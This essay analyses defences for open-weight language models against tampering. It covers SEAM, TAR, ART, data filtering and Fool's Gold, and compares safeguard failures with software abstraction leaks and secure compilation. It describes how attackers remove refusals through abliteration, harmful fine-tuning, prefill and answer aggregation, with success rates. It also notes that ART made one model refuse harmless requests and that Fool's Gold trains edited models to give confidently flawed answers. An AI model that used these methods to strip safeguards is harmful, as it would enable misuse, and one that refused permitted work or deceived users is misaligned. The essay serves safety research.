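SEAM lets the attacker fine-tune the model but tries to make the result useless. Fine-tuning computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the model's error fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compute one gradient on harmful examples and another on harmless ones. Training then minimises their cosine similarity,

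cos(g_harmful, g_harmless) = (g_harmful · g_harmless) / (|g_harmful| × |g_harmless|).

If the cosine between the two gradients is negative, a step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at harmless ones. For example, if g_harmless = (1, 0) and g_harmful = (−0.6, 0.8), their cosine is −0.6. An attacker who moves the weights by 0.1 against the harmful gradient changes them by (0.06, −0.08), and the error on harmless examples rises by about 0.06. SEAM also trains the model on refusals. It makes harmful answers less likely at the outset, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model.

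Wang and colleagues mainly tested Llama 2 7B. SEAM lowered its average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Weak attacks left the model usable but mostly harmless, while the strongest attacks pushed its general score below 30%, close to the score from guessing on some of the tests.

The effect extended to kinds of harm left out of SEAM's training, though not perfectly. Wang and colleagues trained a model on seven of 14 categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the other seven. The weakest attack left the general score at 49.7% and raised the harmfulness score to 11.7%, just over the 10% threshold at which they counted a usable model as compromised. An undefended model reached 27.1% under the same attack.

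Wang and colleagues tested some attacks adapted to SEAM but left for future work others that would teach the model a harmful task while preserving its general ability. Russinovich reports that Zloczower and colleagues (2026) have since found that fine-tuning of this kind defeats tamper-resistance defences as a class.

### Attacks without fine-tuning

SEAM's trap works only if the attacker follows the gradient on harmful examples, which neither abliteration nor prefill does. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tried both attacks on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had trained themselves, one with SEAM and one with TAR. On the BeaverTails set of harmful requests, the attack success rate against the SEAM model rose from 2% to 73%, with nearly all of the increase coming from abliteration. Against the TAR model, it rose from 5% to 28% with both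 attacks combined. The rate against the undefended model rose from 13% to 86%.

These figures are for a persistent attacker. The researchers tried 96 edits of each model and counted a request as fulfilled if any of them worked. When they used separate requests to choose a single edit in advance, abliteration succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM and 6% against TAR. So a fairly casual attacker can defeat SEAM, while most of the rise for TAR came from repeated attempts.

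However, TAR's apparent strength is uncertain. The paper gives two success rates, 33% and 77%, for the full search against TAR on another benchmark. The TAR model had also lost much of its ability, scoring 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original model and 63.0% for the SEAM model.

The researchers then proposed a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to a different attack. At each training step, ART abliterates a copy of the model and adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy is less likely to give harmful answers. A second experiment with Llama 3.1 8B compared the defences on BeaverTails. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

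| Model | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6 | 99 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65 |
| SEAM + ART | 73.6 | 78 |
| TAR + ART | 43.0 | 67 |

ART reduced the success rate of abliteration by 34 percentage points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Adding it to TAR helped against both, though most abliteration attempts still succeeded. SEAM hardly lowered the success rate after fine-tuning, but it is designed to make fine-tuning damage the model's general ability, which this measure wouldn't show. Abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time in this experiment, compared with 26% in the same paper's first experiment on the same benchmark.

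ART can also make a model too cautious. A small Gemma model that had refused no harmless instructions refused 11% of them after the training.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise argues that testing only harmful fine-tuning does not fully measure tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

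### How many steps a safeguard withstands

Researchers often measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the weights once using a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed independent tests and estimated that the best safeguards added after the main training withstand only several hundred steps, but developers often report that their own safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

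Part of that gap comes from counting examples rather than steps. With 50 examples in a batch, 10,000 examples make only 200 steps, so a claim about 10,000 examples can be consistent with the estimate. But some claims were much larger even in steps. When the durability researchers tested TAR, its paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps. A later version, which acknowledges discussions with several of those researchers, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

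A count of steps is also of little use as a measure of security unless the attack is specified. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* draws a comparison with the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A claim about a model could be equally specific about the attack.

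Even a safeguard that takes thousands of training steps to remove might not stop a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues note that this many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though it is unclear how hard the training data would be to get. Attackers may also come to need less skill. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once an AI model can help with the engineering, tamper resistance mostly raises the attacker's costs.

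### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

All of these defences start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed much of it from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They targeted knowledge related to biological weapons and measured it with WMDP.

Their full filter had two stages. The first searched documents for words on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from biology papers. Over 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. The second stage, a small classifier, selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the language model, and the whole process took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre GPUs.

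O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. For the main part of training, they dropped every document that the blocklist flagged, 8.42% of the total, without checking them with the classifier. They used the classifier only in one version of the final training phase, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtering must have removed many harmless documents too, yet the models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

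Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. The 45% that the early TAR model reached in the chat template could therefore reflect good guessing as much as hidden knowledge, although the later recoveries to over 60% are harder to explain that way. O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing them the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that test.

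The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. This was more than ten times what the other defences in the comparison withstood. However, attacks on the models' internal activations raised scores on the multiple-choice test. These attacks failed when the answer options were hidden, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that they taught the models to guess better.

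Despite filtering, the models could still use information in the prompt. When given a paper's abstract that contained the answer, they did well on questions they otherwise couldn't answer. Circuit-breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this ability. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit-breaking.

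How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model may add little. A model might still help a novice understand the paper or combine several. Casper and colleagues say nobody has tested whether large models that are ignorant of a subject are, like human novices, worse at using search tools for it.

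### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

Resistance to 10,000 fine-tuning steps doesn't contradict the estimate of several hundred. That estimate is for safeguards added to a model that already has the knowledge, so fine-tuning only has to make that knowledge accessible again. An attacker who fine-tunes a filtered model has to teach it the subject.

Training on unrelated material can help to show whether a model has lost knowledge or only suppresses it. If the knowledge is gone, text that doesn't contain it shouldn't bring it back. But when the durability researchers fine-tuned the TAR model on biology text that it was meant to retain, its accuracy on the weapons-related questions largely recovered. RepNoise largely failed after training on 100 harmless examples. These results, along with the quantisation experiments in which rounding alone restored unlearned text, suggest that unlearning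 methods often suppress knowledge without removing it.

By contrast, fine-tuning O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on Wikipedia text did not improve their answers about biological threats, though the same fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit-breaking. The comparison with TAR isn't exact, because general biology text is closer to the subject of biological threats than Wikipedia text is. Still, the Wikipedia result and the 10,000-step result together are good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

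Casper and colleagues' estimate rests on tests by outsiders, while O'Brien and colleagues' figure comes from tests of their own models. Both papers list Casper and O'Brien as their first two authors, so the later paper's favourable account of filtering isn't independent confirmation. TAR's reported durability shrank once others tested it, and the same could happen to O'Brien and colleagues' figure.

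A model's ignorance may also be fairly cheap to fix. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion that O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model. A fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. These runs failed, so a successful one would cost more, but many attackers could afford far more than $100. Finding enough good text might be harder than paying for the computing.

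Filtering has also failed in at least one larger model. Casper and colleagues report that the gpt-oss worst-case study found OpenAI's filtering ineffective. The reason is hard to identify because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power the filter used. The attackers in that study could also look things up with a web browser, which filtering doesn't prevent. Larger models may also need more thorough filtering, if they can work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

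Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. This is a serious gap, given the NCSC's warning about attackers using open models.

### Giving false answers after tampering

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace dangerous knowledge with false information by adding incorrect versions of biology papers, written by a language model, to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned from the false papers how to approach biology questions.

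Russinovich had more success in August 2026 with the Fool's Gold method, which leaves the model's knowledge intact and changes what it does after an attack. During training, the method simulates abliteration and rewards the edited model for fluent answers with one critical detail wrong. Separate penalties train the unedited model to keep refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as before.

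A harmless experiment shows that a model can learn to behave differently depending on whether someone has edited it. Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to produce a fixed phrase in response to certain prompts. After training with simulated abliteration, the released model produced the phrase 0.55% of the time and the abliterated model 99.98%. After ordinary training, the released model produced it 78.31% of the time and the abliterated model 0.14%.

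Russinovich then tested the full method on eight models. After abliteration, seven of them responded in 51% to 90% of cases with an answer containing a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more often than undefended models did under the same attack. The rate for the eighth was only 20%. StrongREJECT, which doesn't check whether answers are correct, scored them nearly as high as before.

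Those rates come from using GPT-4.1 as a judge. A human expert confirmed most of the flaws GPT-4.1 had found, but also found many it had missed, in both defended and undefended models. Correcting for these errors roughly halved the estimated benefit.

An attacker can also compare many answers and keep the details they share. With 64 answers per question, this recovered a complete procedure for 8.3% of test questions with Qwen3 14B and 62.5% with Qwen3.5 27B. Further fine-tuning on another model's answers to dangerous questions also weakened the defence considerably. The defence is therefore most useful against someone who has no other source of dangerous knowledge and can't check the model's answers. It doesn't help if the attacker uses a jailbreak prompt instead of editing the weights, or if an undefended copy of the model is already public.

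#### Costs to honest users

People who use abliterated models for legitimate work often download copies someone else has edited. With Fool's Gold, they would get confident errors and no warning. The errors also spread beyond the subjects in the training data. On harmful requests unrelated to chemical, biological or similar weapons, the rate of fatal flaws in an abliterated Qwen3 14B rose from 8% to 41%.

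Some unedited models became slightly less reliable too. On a test of harmless biology protocols, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values about five percentage points more often than the original, but the share of correct answers fell by an average of only about one percentage point across the seven models tested.

A wrong procedure can still be dangerous. Russinovich's audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers could have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models. Someone could also use the technique to hide misleading behaviour in a model for other reasons. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and says that a release would need to warn people that edited copies may give false answers.

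### Keeping control of the weights

A developer can avoid some of these problems by withholding the weights or delaying their release. One option is a staged release, like Kimi K3's. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer offering fine-tuning before the weights are public would usually want to leave the training data unrestricted, so that it can observe realistic misuse. Misusers would then have little reason to disguise their data. But an attacker who knows the weights are coming could wait for them, so a trial period with little observed misuse would be weak evidence that a release is safe.

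The developer could also publish most of the model and keep a few layers on its own servers. Nobody could then run the complete model without the developer, so it could refuse service to people who misuse the model. However, attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts, at least in small models, and it is unclear how much a developer would have to withhold from a large one. The user's computer would also have to exchange data with the server for every token, which would slow the model down.

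Hardware locking would let customers run the whole model, but only on approved machines. In principle, the weights could stay encrypted everywhere except inside a secure chip, which would check that the machine was running approved software before decrypting them. Customers could then use the model but couldn't read, edit or fine-tune its weights. Casper and colleagues consider this useful for niche applications at best, because it requires specialised hardware that many developers and users don't have.

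Another approach is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The customer would hold an encrypted model, and only the developer could encrypt inputs for it. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

None of these arrangements is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't freely run and change the full model. They also give up many benefits of openness, such as independent research on the weights. The protection lasts only while the weights stay secret, because a copy extracted from a single machine is as easy to edit and share as any other downloaded model.

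## Theory: where the software comparison holds and where it fails

Calling a lost safeguard a leak suggests that AI models fail as other software does, and that similar repairs might help. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), which compares AI systems to computers layer by layer, requires such an analogy to rest on real engineering mechanisms and to acknowledge its limits. By that standard, the comparison with Spolsky's leaks holds for only some of the ways models lose their safeguards.

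### Leaks and lost access control

The comparison fits best when a detail of a lower layer affects someone acting in good faith. A student who downloads a 4-bit copy of a model expects the same model in a smaller file. If the copy refuses far fewer dangerous requests, as some of Kadadekar's builds did, the student is affected by a number format they thought they could ignore.

Spolsky's SQL example on Joel on Software has the same structure. SQL, a language for querying databases, lets programmers describe the data they want and leave the method to the database, but some queries take thousands of times longer than logically equivalent ones. Two builds of one model are also supposed to be interchangeable, and the difference appears only when somebody measures the property that differs.

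The description also fits a host that installs the wrong chat template, and a company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data and unintentionally weakens its refusals.

The comparison with leaky abstractions fails when someone downloads a model and runs it without the developer's filter. An abstraction leaks when the details beneath it show through, but here the filter is absent. File permissions are a closer comparison. An operating system can stop one user from reading another's files, but only if the request goes through that operating system. If someone removes the disk and connects it to their own computer, the owner loses control of access and that person can read any file that isn't encrypted.

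Abadi (1998), in *Protection in Programming-Language Translations*, treats permissions as an abstraction. An access matrix is a table of who may do what, for instance with a row for each user and a column for each file. Some lower-level mechanism has to enforce the table, and the table restricts only people who go through that mechanism. Abadi also notes that applets, small programs that a web browser downloads and runs, usually have no protection from the environment that runs them.

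A downloaded model is in the same position as an applet, because whoever runs it can read and change any of its weights. Abliteration uses that access to edit out refusal, so it doesn't depend on a mistake in how the developer stored it.

Accidental leaks and deliberate removal of safeguards need different remedies. Engineers can repair an accidental leak by choosing a better rounding method or testing the template before launch, but neither would hinder a person who wants the refusals gone. The developer's main decisions against such a person come before release, when it chooses who gets the weights and what knowledge to leave out of them.

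Attackers can also exploit a genuine leak. Programs on the same computer rely on memory isolation, which means that using one memory address shouldn't alter the data at another. But the cells in modern memory chips are so small that they interfere with each other. If a program reads the same row of cells often enough in a short time, bits in neighbouring rows can flip. Engineers call this Rowhammer, and *RowHammer* (2019) reports such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three manufacturers. A program could therefore change another program's data without permission, even if the software enforcing isolation had no bugs. *GPUHammer* (2025) used flipped bits in a graphics processor's memory to cut the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%.

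Harmful fine-tuning through an API resembles Rowhammer more than a stolen disk. The customer has no direct access to the weights, but a suitable set of examples can still remove the refusals. The provider can respond with checks and repairs because it still controls the machine, though such repairs may not last. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that error-correcting memory was enough to stop the first four Rowhammer attacks on graphics processors, then presents an attack on processors that have it.

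### A promise without a specification

TCP, the internet protocol in Spolsky's main example, has a written specification, and the computers at each end can usually detect when the connection fails to meet it. If the cable is cut, for example, the program eventually gets an error.

A model gives no such signal when it answers a request it should have refused. Researchers measure refusal as a tendency. If a model declines 98 of 100 harmful requests, nothing in its other two replies marks them as errors. Developers publish policies on what their models should decline, but a person or another model has to decide whether a reply complies, and they often disagree, as Kaya and the judge model did.

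*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), which applies Spolsky's law to generative AI, describes abstraction layers as contracts. A contract for refusal is missing most of its terms, such as how far the refusal rate may fall and which number formats the contract covers. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers are producing safety mechanisms faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them.

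A developer could supply some of the terms by promising, for example, that a model will refuse at least 97% of a named set of requests when it runs at 8 bits or more with its own chat template. The promise would still be statistical, but outsiders could show if it was broken.

The consequences of a leak also differ. Most of Spolsky's leaks waste time. A program that works through a large table of numbers in the wrong direction can run far more slowly, because the computer has to keep fetching new pages of memory, and whoever is waiting for the result will probably notice. His example of mail that went astray when a file server failed is closer to the AI case, because the system did the wrong thing and carried on. A host whose model has lost some of its refusals may see only lower costs and satisfied customers, while any harm falls on somebody else.

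### Atwood's objection

Some programmers think that Spolsky's law says very little. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*, a post by Jeff Atwood, begins with a passage that calls the law "overly dogmatic" and otherwise "essentially true, but rather inane". The passage gives one counterexample, software for very large whole numbers, which behaves the same however the processor multiplies, except perhaps in speed. Atwood's own conclusion is milder. He doesn't think he has ever used an abstraction that didn't leak, and he prefers to ask whether programmers are better off with an abstraction than without it.

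The objection is strong for AI models. Under the law, abstractions leak "to some degree", which would be true of a model that lost a tenth of a point of refusal after rounding and of one that lost 68 points. No audit of quantised models could refute the law, and it doesn't help predict which builds will fail.

But a law that predicts little can still help engineers decide where to look, as an example in Atwood's post shows. A query for 48 posts from the website Stack Overflow took 827 milliseconds. Asking only for the posts' ID numbers took 260 milliseconds, and fetching one post by its number took 3 milliseconds. Getting all the posts in 49 separate queries would therefore take 260 + 48 × 3 = 404 milliseconds, about half as long as asking for them at once. A programmer who looked only at the programming language would have no reason to expect this. Atwood concludes that programmers need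 to know what the database is doing. In *Respecting Abstraction*, he also grants that knowledge of the lower layers is critical for troubleshooting, though he thinks programmers should spend most of their effort fixing leaks instead of bypassing the abstraction.

The same habit helps with models. If a hosted model starts to answer requests that it used to refuse, an engineer can check the filter, the system prompt, the template, the sampling settings, the number format and the weights in turn. In Fafuła's study of share-price predictions, the first results came from a model with an outdated template, and someone who hadn't checked the template could have blamed abliteration for the effects.

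### Attackers below the abstraction

Spolsky's law doesn't distinguish accidents from attacks, but a branch of computer science called secure compilation does. A compiler translates a program from the source language, which programmers write, into lower-level code for a machine. Researchers in this field ask whether the things a programmer has good reason to believe about the source program remain true when the translated program runs alongside hostile code that doesn't follow the source language's rules.

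In one of Abadi's examples, a Java program stores a number x in a private field. Java's rules let outside code set x but not read it, so a programmer might keep a secret there. Suppose a smaller unit nested inside the program also uses x. The lower-level code, called bytecode, had no nesting, so the compiler separated the two units and added a small function to let the inner one read x. Other bytecode could then call that function and read the secret. The program still did everything its author had asked of it, so ordinary testing would have found nothing wrong.

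Abadi explains the failure with a standard called full abstraction. A translation meets this standard only if programs that no source-level code can tell apart can't be told apart by lower-level code either. Outside Java code can't distinguish a version of the program with x = 1 from one with x = 2, but bytecode can by calling the added function.

Publishing a model's weights fails a similar test. An API customer can't tell a model that never learned how to make a nerve agent from one that learned it but always refuses to say, if both decline every request on the subject in the same words. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals and find out. Dombrowski and colleagues' Llama models came close to this case, because refusals hid most of the difference between the small models and the large ones.

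Full abstraction isn't always the right standard. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) recommends choosing the security property that matters and asking whether it survives. One of its examples is a library for TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic to secure websites. Researchers may be able to prove that the library's interface never reveals the server's private key. But a real server combines the library with a great deal of older code, and an attacker who uses a bug to take over that code can read the key from memory. The guarantees are then "completely lost", even though the proof about the library was correct.

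Abate and colleagues call a property robust if the program keeps it whatever other code it runs with. Write C[P] for a program P running with other code C, and P↓ for the compiled version of P. The compiler preserves robust properties if, for every program P and every property π,

if C[P] satisfies π for all source-level C, then C′[P↓] satisfies π for all low-level C′.

Checking a few typical examples of C′ isn't enough, because the attacker chooses C′. This standard is demanding, but Abate and colleagues proved that a translation between two simple languages can meet even the strongest version. They also found that the protection a system needs depends on the property. Preventing attackers from altering a program's data requires less protection than keeping the data secret.

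An open-weight model is harder to protect than a compiled library. Hostile code usually runs on the same machine as the library, and the operating system or processor can put a barrier between them. Someone who has the weights can rewrite the model. They could also discard it and train a new one, so no safeguard in the weights can survive an attacker with unlimited resources. A useful definition therefore has to assume a limit on the attacker's resources.

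### Surviving a budget

Let c be a change to a model M, such as rounding, retraining or editing, and let H(c(M)) be the harm that the changed model could do, as measured by a fixed test. A safeguard survives a budget B if

the maximum of H(c(M)), over all changes c with cost(c) ≤ B,

stays below a stated limit. The cost could be in dollars, training steps or hours of expert work. The test should measure ability as well as willingness.

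The idea of a budget already appears in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which separates strong resistance, which withstands any number of training steps, from weak resistance, which withstands only a limited number. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, instead measure how long the fastest successful attack in a stated family takes. That time determines the budget a safeguard can withstand within that family. If the fastest attack needs 300 steps, the safeguard survives any budget up to 299.

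An average is more useful for changes that people make in good faith:

average harm = sum of p(c) × H(c(M)) over ordinary changes c,

where p(c) is the share of users who make change c. Suppose 70% of users run an 8-bit copy that fulfils 2% of harmful requests, 25% run a 4-bit copy that fulfils 4%, and 5% fine-tune the model on harmless data, after which it fulfils 16%. The average is 3.2%. If an attacker can raise the rate to 90% by spending $10, the maximum at that budget is at least 90%. With a limit of 10%, the safeguard passes on the average and fails on the maximum. The average also hides the fine-tuned models, which are over the limit, so a careful developer would check each common change separately too.

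In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues similarly distinguish a safety regime without adversaries from a security regime with motivated attackers. Their defence rewrites some of the weights so that the model behaves almost exactly as before but breaks down under ordinary fine-tuning. They also proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of such defences, including their own, by making the model larger. In one small model, making the defence 100 times as strong raised the necessary enlargement only from about four times to about ten times. The defence could prevent accidents and deter attackers with little money or skill, but the researchers don't expect it to stop a state that wants to develop weapons.

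Nobody can try every change to a real model, so tests can show that a safeguard fails at a given budget but can't prove that it survives.

Tests that stop early are especially unreliable. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tried six defences on four models and found that harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs when the same harmful training continued. The developer must choose a defence before release, while the attacker can choose the budget afterwards. If AI agents take over more of the engineering, as *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* predicts, attackers will also be able to do more with the same budget over time, so a claim that a defence withstands a given budget should include a date.

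### The three kinds of safeguard

External safeguards such as filters fail by both measures once the weights are downloaded, because attackers and honest users both run the model without them. If the provider runs the model, ordinary changes such as a new number format leave the filters in place. The maximum depends on how much an attacker would have to spend to get past the filters or steal the weights.

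Refusal training holds up much better on average than in the worst case. Eight-bit copies and many 4-bit ones refuse about as often as the originals, and harmless fine-tuning usually removes only part of the behaviour. But Young's most effective edits of recent models left few refusals. More refusal training may not change this. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) counts improved training as one better layer of defence rather than several, and an attacker who can edit the weights can attack all of that training at once.

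Data filtering should do well on the average, because hardly anyone teaches a model about biological weapons by accident. The maximum is in dispute. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on scientific text. In the February paper by Rosati and colleagues, a filtered model was still below 50% on WMDP's biology questions after 510 steps with one choice of training settings. With another choice, however, it passed 60% after about 126 steps, and the maximum depends on this faster result.

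The October paper by Rosati and colleagues gives a theoretical reason for doubt. A model can contain no information about a task and still learn it immediately. For example, a model with a single weight, a, takes an input x of +1 or −1 and outputs a × x, and the right answer is x. If a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, and the model gets every answer right.

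Another small model outputs a × b × x. If a = 0 and b = 1, it always outputs 0 and also learns the task in one step. If both weights are 0, it still always outputs 0, but the slope is zero for both weights, so ordinary training never changes them. Both versions contain equally little information about the answer, so evidence that a model lacks some knowledge isn't enough to show how fast it could learn it.

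Rosati and colleagues then tested this on O'Brien and colleagues' models. They rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form that gives the same answers but learns at a different speed. They trained each model for 293 steps on some of the WMDP biology questions and held others back. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly afterwards.

| Model | Questions used in training | Questions held back |
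|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3 | 54.0 |

They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance after accounting for the form of the weights. The first column supports this, but the second is less clear. On the held-out questions, rewriting closed more than half of the gap and left 6 points, which could be chance with only three runs per model. The comparison also sets a filtered model that was rewritten to learn faster beside an unfiltered model in its original form, and the unfiltered model might have learned faster too if it had been rewritten.

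Training on test questions also differs from training on scientific text, because a model can improve by learning how the questions are written. The experiment therefore doesn't overturn O'Brien and colleagues' result, but it does show that they tested only one form of the weights, when an attacker would use whichever form was easiest to retrain. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still be useful, but not that the absence of information guarantees slow recovery.

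### What could play the part of the key

Exposing a lower layer doesn't have to destroy a guarantee. The encryption methods that protect internet traffic are public, and an eavesdropper may have a complete copy of an encrypted message. The message stays secret because reading it requires a key that only the sender and receiver have. A machine that tried a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try all 2¹²⁸ possible values of a 128-bit key. In the terms used above, the message's secrecy survives any budget an attacker could have for guessing the key.

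Encryption still leaks in Spolsky's sense. Abadi describes building a private channel by sending encrypted messages over a public one. Eavesdroppers can see that messages are passing, resend copies of them, and sometimes notice that two are the same. Engineers can counter these problems, for example by adding something different to each message before encrypting it. A leaked key is more serious, because anyone who recorded the earlier messages can then read them.

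An open-weight model has nothing that corresponds to the key. The dangerous knowledge and the refusal behaviour are in the same file, and an attacker needs no secret to separate them. Knowledge the model lacks is the nearest substitute, because the attacker has to get it elsewhere. But much of it is in published papers, and learning it takes far less work than guessing a key.

A closed model's weights are like an encryption key in that the provider could publish a full account of how the model's refusals work without giving anyone the means to edit them. However, a company can replace a stolen key for future messages, while a stolen model remains useful to the thief.

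In their February paper, Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at hardware attestation, functional encryption and model compilation. The hardware locking described earlier relies on hardware attestation, in which a machine proves what software it is running. With functional encryption, a special key lets its holder compute one approved function of encrypted data and learn nothing else about the data. If that function were the whole model, including its refusals, a customer could in principle run the model without being able to edit it.

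Even a system like this would differ from ordinary encryption, which protects people who trust each other from an outsider. A developer often can't tell in advance which customers it needs to restrain. A key that lets a customer ask about vaccines also lets them ask about biological weapons. The system could prevent people from editing the refusals, but the refusals would still have to withstand jailbreaks.

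### Testing the finished system

A system can fail even when each of its layers passes its own tests. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a network at M.I.T. that checked packets for errors on each hop between gateways, the computers that connected its local networks. The checks didn't cover data while it was inside a gateway, but programmers assumed that they made the network reliable. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to find and correct the errors by comparing the files with old listings.

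Saltzer and colleagues recommend an end-to-end check. The receiving program reads back the saved file, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends it to the original computer for comparison. If the checksums differ, the original computer sends the file again. This can catch an error wherever it arose. Lower-level checks are still worthwhile because they reduce how often the whole file must be resent, but they can't replace the end-to-end check.

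Several parties can handle a model in the same way. The developer tests the 16-bit weights, someone else makes a 4-bit copy and checks its quality, and a host checks that its software runs. All three tests can succeed even if the copy has lost many of its refusals, as happened in nine of Kadadekar's builds. Somebody should therefore test the system that users get, with its final weights, number format, template, reasoning mode and filters.

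Such a test is weaker than a checksum, because it covers only a sample of requests and depends on a judge. In the file-transfer example, the people at both ends also want an accurate copy. A hospital that hosts a model has good reason to check that it still refuses dangerous requests, but someone who downloads the weights to remove the refusals does not, and the developer can't run the check for them. The developer can only try to anticipate the result by attacking its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.
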